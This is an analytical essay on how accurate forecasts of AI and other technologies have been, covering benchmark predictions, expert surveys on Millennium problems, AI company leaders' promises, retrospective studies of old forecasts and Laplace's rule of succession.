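| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, though OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. It raised the starting score on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7%, so late respondents had less to predict.

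The same people did worse on revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but revenue also grew 4.8-fold in a year when many respondents assumed it would double or triple. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share of 0.625%.

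The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its models under its 2023 safety framework. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, 65% that the model autonomy level would do the same, and 30% that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks would rise from medium to high. All three levels rose. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion.) The average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Epoch AI found that many respondents had correctly doubted that AI would invent new kinds of threat, but had not expected it to give meaningful help to people with little training, which was enough to raise the CBRN level. This mistake matters for inability arguments because the respondents underestimated a dangerous capability even though most of them were worried about AI.

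The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys several hundred experts. In late 2025, its median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems, because the test had only 15. In spring 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long a human expert needs) that AI can complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

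*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027, is the one prominent forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded it in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. These figures correspond to slip factors of roughly 1.5 and 1.3. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while scores on SWE-Bench Verified were well behind. Grading even a detailed forecast takes judgement. For example, METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace implied by the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on its published graph, because the graph contained an error.

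### When will AI solve a Millennium problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The other six included the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, and a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Forecasters often used these problems to represent the hardest intellectual work that AI might do.

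The organisation AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes its 2023 survey, in which the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to solve such a problem within 27 years, or by 2050. This was the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks in the survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next survey, conducted a year later. The median answer in that survey was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

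In August and September 2025, LEAP asked a slightly easier question, which counted substantial help from AI as well as a full solution. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. But the experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

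The experts who gave low probabilities had reasonable arguments. Many pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That is a rate of 4% a year, which gives 1 − 0.96⁵ = 18% over five years, close to the panel's 20%. But those were 25 years of human effort, so the rate is weak evidence of what AI could do. Others argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem needs new ideas. One wrote that "the current generation of AI" seemed unable to do such creative work. This may have been true, but the question was about later generations. Some also noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so part of their doubt was about the award process.

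Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was a stricter question, requiring the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, the median forecast was December 2033. By August 2025, a month after AI reached the gold standard at the Olympiad, it was August 2035, and in June 2026 it was December 2035. The forecast moved two years later while AI was getting much better at mathematics. Fewer than 20 people had contributed to it, and some had probably not updated their answers.

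In July 2026 an AI model settled a problem that had "tortured mathematicians since 1939" (Fortune, 2026). In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*). On 6 October it released solutions to more than a hundred other problems. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he had considered one of them, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction".

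Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day several independent programs had checked it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work towards the right setting, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

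| Forecast | Made in | Even chance by | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | 2050 | 0.11 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | About 2054 | 0.06 |
| LEAP experts | September 2025 | About 2038, on a straight line between their figures | 0.1 |
| Metaculus, independent AI and published proof | June 2026 | December 2035 | Open |

These slip factors are calculated with the Riemann proof as the solution, and would be slightly lower with Navier–Stokes. They are similar to Wilbur Wright's 0.04 for powered flight. The Metaculus question remains open because Claude had Alpöge's help and no journal has published the proof. On LEAP's question, a forecast of 20% by 2030 has a Brier score of 0.64. One outcome can't refute that forecast, but the experts who said 50% scored much better.

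Forecasters had little warning of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even shortly before it was announced. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Metaculus expected a proof around 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Claude did no better. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05%. A week after the announcement, prediction markets put the chance that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be resolved by 2028 at more than 50%, up from 5%. Mowshowitz thinks this increase was too large.

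In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that many people now choose a later sign instead. Solving a mathematical problem doesn't show that AI will be dangerous, but anyone who chose that sign believing it was decades away relied on a forecast that failed.

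### What company leaders promised

The leaders of AI companies have mostly been too optimistic. In December 2024, xAI's Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman expected agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to start changing what companies produced that year. In March, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

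None of these claims came fully true on time. Altman was roughly right about programming, where agents spread quickly in 2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo note that agents for everyday chores had trouble attracting users. If Amodei meant the code at leading AI companies, AI had reached that level by the time of Kokotajlo's Senate testimony in September 2026, so the slip factor is at most 3, using the longer of Amodei's two deadlines. If he meant all the world's software, the claim is still unresolved.

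Todd, who has written about AI timelines for years, compared the main groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18. This slip factor of 1 to 3 is a rule of thumb, not a count of every claim, and it is weaker evidence about forecasts of years because it comes from forecasts of months. Todd also found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most LEAP forecasts were far more conservative than the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

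An example from mathematics shows why people shouldn't simply ignore forecasts by the leaders of AI companies. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and would do so within a year or a year and a half. LEAP's more optimistic experts treated this as strong evidence, while the others mostly ignored or dismissed it. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the Millennium problems. The problem Hassabis meant was Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI announced a solution to it 20 months after his forecast.

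| Who and when | Claim | Stated ground | Date implied | Outcome | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | Early AI programs | 1967 | 1997 | 4 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines tackle the hardest problems in science | A lizard's brain is most of the way to a baby's | 1978 | Far too early | About 4 |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Programs that play games and handle language | About 1997 | Too early | About 2 or more |
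| Musk, December 2024 | AI likely to exceed any single human | None | End of 2025 | Not by then | More than 1 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | Recent progress | End of 2027 | Not yet due | Open |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | A Millennium problem solved in 12 to 18 months | Work with mathematicians | July 2026 | September 2026, by OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Recent progress | September 2025 | By September 2026 at leading AI companies | At most 3 |
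| Clay Institute president, June 2025 | AI is very far from saying anything serious about the problems | None | Distant | 15 months | None |

### Test scores and effects in the world

Recent forecasts were too low or about right for most benchmarks, but forecasts of AI's real-world effects were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. One reason is that companies can train models on tasks that a computer can score, by giving them huge numbers of problems, checking the answers automatically and reinforcing whatever worked. Mathematics suits this method well because a program such as Lean can check a whole proof, whereas other kinds of research usually have no such check. Epoch AI warns that even RE-Bench, which is meant to represent AI research, has tidy problems with quick feedback, unlike real projects with millions of lines of code.

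Forecasters also misread the trends. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% in the year of the AI Digest survey, which is more than four doublings. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but the score had reached 94% by September. He had also guessed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to its earlier rate, but it didn't. However, scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%. People who extended the trend on SWE-Bench Verified expected too much, and the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* both forecast too high.

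AI's effects outside the laboratory also depend on customers, regulators and habits. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who expected robotaxis to spread slowly, compared AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. The comparison fits robotaxis and the slow growth of public concern, but not AI companies' revenue, which exceeded even the enthusiasts' forecasts. According to Todd, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. So no single correction works for every forecast about AI. Doubling every predicted wait, for example, would have worked well for company leaders' claims but badly for the surveys of researchers.

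### How far these results can be trusted

The evidence comes from few questions, and the answers are closely linked. The same improvement in language models lay behind the outcomes of all four AI questions in the 2022 tournament. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, that all four outcomes would happen, and the forecasts would have failed badly. If the outcomes always came together or not at all, the four questions would amount to a single surprise, with a chance of a few per cent. The true chance is somewhere in between, and more mathematics benchmarks from the same years would add little evidence.

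Almost all the scored forecasts cover 2019 to 2026, a period of rapid growth in AI investment. A rule that worked in those years, such as "expect benchmarks to rise faster than experts say", might fail if investment slowed. After the failures of the 1960s, forecasters in 1973 had good reason to expect slower progress than experts predicted.

Small changes in a survey's wording can also move the answer by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, which means nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Answer format also mattered, since people who gave probabilities for fixed years put the every-task milestone 34 years away, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues combined the two formats with equal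 weight because they didn't know which was more accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

Safety arguments depend most on long-run forecasts, and the record doesn't show whose long-run forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

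## How often are technology forecasts right when all of them are counted?

It is too early to check most long-run forecasts about AI, but forecasts of other technologies go back more than a century. Many of the best-known ones are remembered because they were wrong, so they show how experts go wrong but not how often. A few researchers have checked as many forecasts as they could from whole collections of old ones. The share they judged right ranges from 14% to 76%, partly because they used different standards for what counts as right.

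### Why famous mistakes give no base rate

Suppose experts make 100 claims that something is impossible, and ten turn out wrong. Eight of those ten become famous, while the 90 correct claims are forgotten because there is little to say about a machine that still doesn't exist. Someone who knows only the famous claims sees eight failures out of eight, when the real failure rate is 10%. They would see the same thing if 90 of the claims had been wrong and eight of those had become famous, so we can't tell from the famous examples whether such claims fail 10% or 90% of the time.

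Picking out individual forecasters causes the same problem. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right. Luu's *Futurist predictions* puts the accuracy of the futurist Ray Kurzweil at 7%. A writer can therefore make forecasting look reliable or unreliable by choosing which of the two to cite.

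In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is "almost certainly right", and when he says that it is impossible, he is "very probably wrong". These are claims about how often scientists are right, but Clarke supported them with a handful of striking failures and never counted the claims of impossibility that had held up. The part about possibility is also hard to refute, because it sets no date by which the thing must happen.

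Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses two such stories to argue that human-level AI may look decades away until shortly before it arrives. Wilbur Wright guessed that flight was fifty years off. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky is more careful than Clarke. He grants that people also called flight decades away when it really was, and argues only that experts feel the same way about a technology whether it is decades away or close. He returned to the Wrights in a book with Nate Soares, according to Aaronson's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

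The stories prove that people at the centre of a field can be confidently wrong about the next two or three years, so an expert's forecast of "fifty years" doesn't rule out two years. But to know how much that forecast should reassure us, we would need to know how often experts have made it and been right. Fermi's mistake doesn't show that he was overconfident, since someone who is justifiably 90% confident will still be wrong one time in ten.

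Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years, and only two answered. One said AI wouldn't score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Unlike "very far off", this forecast could be checked. A few months later the best score rose from between 50 and 60% to about 70%, so the forecast had not been proved wrong when Yudkowsky wrote.

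### Grounds for calling something impossible

Impossibility claims are safest when a well-tested law of nature rules out the thing itself. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion machines in 1775, and nobody has ever built one, because a machine that works forever without fuel would have to create energy from nothing. Relativity rules out signals faster than light. In 2011 physicists in Italy timed neutrinos that seemed to exceed that speed, but the following year they traced the result mainly to a badly connected cable.

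A claim can rest on a sound law and still depend on a guess about methods. Clarke imagines telling a physicist of 1890 that two pieces of uranium, brought together suddenly, would release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The physicist would have replied that energy must come from somewhere and that no known source was nearly strong enough. He would have been right about conservation of energy but relying on an incomplete list of sources. Simon Newcomb's case against the aeroplane had the same weakness, since it combined a sound scaling law with an unsound assumption about the design.

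Other claims are only that no known method will work. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Around 1860 physicists began to determine it by analyzing starlight with the spectroscope, which Clarke thinks nobody could have imagined in Comte's day. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, called energy from atoms "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before Fermi's chain reaction. Bar-Hillel's argument about translation was also of this kind, and it held up much longer. Some such claims have not failed. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected people to be able to hibernate for months by 2000. A doctor who had replied that no foreseeable method would make this possible would still be right.

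The last reason for doubting a technology is that it would cost too much or work too badly to be useful. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 19th century, but engineers couldn't make its parts precisely enough. The Astronomer Royal, George Airy, called it "worthless" in 1842, and about forty years later a biographer wrote that it would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility forever. That judgement held until electronic computers arrived in the 1940s. Kahn and Wiener also expected people to use nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Engineers had already shown that the method worked by blasting a large crater in Nevada, but a sceptic who doubted that it would ever be practical has been right so far.

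Claims about cost and reliability need a date more than the others do, because prices fall and parts improve. Most claims that AI can't do something are based on the limits of known methods or on unreliability, not on a law of nature, so later progress could make them false.

### Checking whole collections of forecasts

Hibernation and nuclear mining come from a list of 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely" before the end of the twentieth century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight technologists and futurists rate all 100 on a scale from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that left the judges wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the best rated,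 and hibernation was among the worst.

Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for each forecast, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, inferred roughly how likely they thought the forecasts were. Kahn and Wiener said they would bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five", on a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. The top of that range is five to one in favour, or 83%, so they must have thought each item on the main list more likely than that. They also said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the main list. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he admits that they were ambiguous about how far they meant to predict anything.

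Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored about 300 forecasts by their timing. They counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the prediction and that date. For example, a 1990 forecast that something would happen in 2000 succeeded if it happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38 to 39% of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did.

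Carie Mullins, who had worked on that study, then applied the same 30% window to forecasts for ten or more years ahead, on subjects that ranged from population to space technology. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Her team managed to check 435 of them and found 152 successes, or 35%. They left 12 extreme failures out of the statistical tests, which therefore covered 423. The success rates differed greatly between forecasting methods:

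| Method | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Describing a trend without numbers | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 | 61 | 16% |
| Analysis of other sources | 1 | 8 | 13% |
| Several methods together | 7 | 7 | 100% |

The subject mattered too, though Mullins's counts by subject add up to only 147 successes:

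| Subject | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 56 | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 47 | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 7 | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 17 | 91 | 19% |

The low score for experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. Mullins also found that accuracy did not drop for forecasts further into the future. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36% of the time, and those for exactly ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time. This conflicts with the sharp fall that Fye and colleagues had found.

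Kott and Perconti's own study gave the most encouraging result. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts and could give partial credit. A forecast counted as right if, by 2020 and in any country, the system it described had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

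### Why the scores differ so much

Suppose someone predicts in 1995 that a weapon will exist in 2020, and it appears in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right because the weapon exists by 2020. Mullins would count it as wrong because the weapon came 15 years early, and a 25-year forecast can be off by at most 7.5 years either way. Both rules are sound, but they suit different uses. A research manager may only need to know that the weapon is achievable, while someone who has to build a defence against it would have 15 fewer years than the forecast implied.

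| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Within 30% of the forecast wait | 38 to 39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 on many subjects, ten or more years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast wait | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on land warfare in 2020 | Available by 2020 | 76% |

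Some of Kott and Perconti's forecasts were also easier, such as the one that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield. Kott and Perconti removed forecasts too vague to judge, and where a source said something was possible if research went well, they rewrote it as a plain prediction. They led the Army's research laboratory, and the judges were Army employees, which may have made the grading generous.

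### Muehlhauser's objections

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, hoping to learn how far it could rely on long-range forecasts, but he was disappointed. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, and he thinks the earlier studies have many of the same faults.

Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to score. The RAND report predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions. Other forecasts were so loose that the event had apparently already happened. The same report predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, and Mullins's team scored this as an error of 42 years because the bazooka dates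 from 1942.

Scoring every forecast by its timing produced other odd results. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990, which was only 3.3 percentage points below the actual figure of 58.5%. But employment had reached 55% in 1985, just before the window opened, so the forecast was scored as a failure.

The forecasts that nobody could check are a larger problem. Mullins's team judged 761 forecasts specific enough to assess but could determine the outcomes of only 435, of which 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate across all 761 would be 20% if the rest all failed and 63% if they all succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but the published 35% applies to the full set only if the unchecked forecasts succeeded about as often as the checked ones.

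Almost none of the old forecasters stated probabilities. A forecaster who gets half of their predictions right is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each one, but overconfident if they were 90% sure. Without probabilities, we can't tell which is the case unless the forecaster indicated their confidence in an offhand remark about betting, as Kahn and Wiener did.

Muehlhauser's last main complaint is that there is no good baseline for judging the forecasts' accuracy. Anyone can score highly with easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Mullins did compare the forecasts with random guesses, assuming that an event was equally likely in any of 59 years and that forecasts ran from 1 to 36 years ahead, or 18.5 on average. The window in which a guess counts as correct then averages 1 + 0.6 × 18.5 = 12.1 years, so a guess succeeds about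 12.1/59 = 21% of the time. Muehlhauser doesn't find this comparison convincing, since many of the forecasts weren't about timing. A fairer baseline would be a simple extension of the existing trend, or a poll of educated people at the time.

Mullins also overstated what the comparison showed. She reported that every method beat guessing, but she tested only whether any method was worse than guessing. The experts' success rate was below the 21% expected from guessing. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, but that doesn't show that the experts did better than guessing.

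The political scientist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults by asking experts precise questions in advance and collecting probabilities. In the results that Muehlhauser cites, the experts' accuracy was low for short-range forecasts and fell modestly for longer-range ones. Forecasts one or two years ahead explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and forecasts usually three to five years ahead explained about 13%. But Tetlock asked about elections, economies and wars, and very few of his ten-year questions had reached their end dates.

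### Computing, and errors in both directions

Three studies that used different methods all found that forecasts about computing and information technology were more accurate than others. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication as correct, against 50% or less in every other field. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. In Kott and Perconti's sample, the average was 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Part of that gap comes from contradictions between their sources. One forecast was that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another was that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons, so they couldn't both be right. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns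 contradicted each other in a similar way.

Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Forecasts of numerical trends also did well in Mullins's study, which fits this explanation. But a steady trend helps only if it measures what people want to predict. Fusion's triple product rose about as steadily as anything in computing, but it was little help in predicting the price of electricity. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were also forecasting about computers, but they couldn't tell from the growth in computing power how much of it intelligence would require. The studies therefore give some reason to trust forecasts of measured quantities such as the cost of computing, and much less reason to trust a date for human-level AI.

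Fye and colleagues and Mullins both report that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This is evidence against the assumption that technology always comes later than promised, but Mullins could calculate an error in years only for the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had happened. The comparison leaves out the other 187, many of which were presumably too optimistic. Of the 58 expert forecasts in her tests, 19 came true, on average about six years sooner than predicted, and 39 did not come true. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when.

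These studies contain very few impossibility claims. Mullins states that her data include no negative forecasts, though Muehlhauser found at least one, a correct prediction that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Kott and Perconti's list has four predictions that a technology would not be available. One of them, that networks would be unable to distribute images on the battlefield, was plainly wrong. Kott and Perconti did not try to count the technologies that arrived without being predicted, and they consider such a miss as serious as a false promise.

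The best and oldest evidence comes from Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which examined predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on track to. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more or less accurate than predictions of change, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. People were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects on the world than at predicting the technology itself.

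## What base rates does the record support?

Studies that counted old forecasts found success rates from 14% to 76%, and the histories of flight, fusion, translation, driving and AI contain errors in both directions. No single rate covers all of this, because a forecast that extends a trend in computing fails much less often than a founder's promise. A separate rate for each kind of claim is more useful:

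| Kind of claim | What the rate measures | Best guess | Range | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast in computing | It exists by the date | 80% | 50 to 90% | Albright, Kott and Perconti | Count, with a judged range |
| Dated forecast in another field | It exists by the date | 45% | 30 to 65% | Albright, Kott and Perconti, Wise | Count, with a judged range |
| Dated forecast in any field | The date is off by no more than 30% of the wait | 35% | 14 to 63% | Mullins, Fye and colleagues | Count |
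| Promise by people building the thing | Slip factor | 2 | 1 to 8 | 17 promises about fusion, translation, driving and AI | Judgment, from selected cases |
| Expert claim that an AI task is decades away | It arrives in less than half the forecast wait | 30% | 10 to 60% | Forecasts about AI and driving | Judgment |
| Impossible by a well-tested law of nature | Someone does it within 20 years | Under 1% | 0 to 1% | Perpetual motion, signals faster than light | Judgment |
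| Impossible by any known method | Someone does it within 20 years | 20% | 5 to 50% | Newcomb, Comte, Rutherford, Bar-Hillel | Judgment |
| Too costly or unreliable to be useful | It becomes useful within 20 years | 30% | 10 to 60% | Airy, Melville, nuclear mining | Judgment |

The range for computing goes down to 50% because most of the successful forecasts extended an existing trend, and there is no comparable trend for forecasting the date of human-level AI.

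The slip factor of 2 is the median for 17 dated promises made by the people or organisations doing the work, from Léon Dostert's in 1954 to Dario Amodei's about AI-written code in 2025. On an ordinary reading, none of the promises came true on time. About half of the slip factors are minimums because the promised thing still hasn't arrived, so the median will probably rise. But writers remember promises that failed, which makes the sample look worse than the average promise. Benjamin Todd's rule of thumb for recent AI company leaders is a factor of 1 to 3, which has a similar middle value.

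Claims that an AI task is decades away have a mixed record. The computer scientists who said in 1972 that human-level AI would take more than 50 years were right, and so was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who said that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not achievable in the foreseeable future. The researchers who put a Millennium problem 27 years away were off by 24 years, and Rodney Brooks was wrong about when robotaxis would let riders choose their stops. The recent misses share a cause, the rapid improvement of AI since 2023, so they count for less than independent errors would. The top of the range suits tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs.

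How often impossibility claims fail depends as much on the number of years considered as on the grounds for the claim. Builders refuted Simon Newcomb's claim within two years and Ernest Rutherford's within nine, but Auguste Comte's claim about the stars lasted about 25 years and Bar-Hillel's more than 50. Two of the four therefore failed within 20 years. The true failure rate over that period is probably lower than one half, because people rarely write about impossibility claims that held up.

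Four case histories can't yield a precise rate for any of these. Suppose the builders in flight, fusion, translation and driving all missed their dates. If 53% of such promises came true, four picked at random would all fail 0.47⁴, or about 5%, of the time. So four failures out of four would be consistent with a success rate anywhere from almost zero to about half. Counting 17 promises instead of four fields helps less than it seems to, because many of the promises rested on the same mistake. Nissan, BMW and Ford, for example, all underestimated the same rare events on the road.

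### Laplace's rule

A success rate is hard to estimate for something that has never happened, such as a fusion plant selling electricity. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases while considering whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He supposed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial all values of that chance are equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives

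**P(success on the next trial) = 1 / (*n* + 2)**

You get this answer by adding one imagined success and one imagined failure to the real trials, then taking the share of successes.

For fusion, if each year since Homi Bhabha's 1955 forecast counts as a failed trial, there have been 71 failures, and the chance of success in the next year is 1/73, or 1.4%. The chance of failure in all of the next ten years is 72/73 × 73/74 × … × 81/82, which cancels to 72/82, or 88%. The chance that a plant sells electricity within ten years is therefore about 12%.

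The answer from Laplace's rule can depend on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil's version avoids this problem by giving something that hasn't happened in *T* years a *t*/(*T* + *t*) chance of happening in the next *t* years. For fusion this gives 10/81, still about 12%, because the unit makes little difference after a long history.

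A more serious problem is that the rule starts out far too optimistic. As *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains, it gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance on the first trial. Applied to yearly trials when AI research began, it would have given a 91% probability of human-level AI within ten years. It also makes eventual success certain, because the probability of no success shrinks to zero as the years go on. The rule therefore excludes from the start the possibility that the event is impossible.

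### Why counting years failed for the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians tried to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Alpöge's proof came in November 2026. Based on the 166 years of failure before that year, Laplace's rule would have given a 1/168 chance, or 0.6%, of a proof in 2026. Data on other conjectures would have given nearly the same answer, since AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year.

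Mathematics has many old problems, so some will be solved even if each has only a 0.6% chance in a given year. A hundred conjectures with those odds would produce a solution about every 20 months. But OpenAI released solutions to more than a hundred problems on a single day in October. Even if many of them were much less famous, that is hard to reconcile with the old rate.

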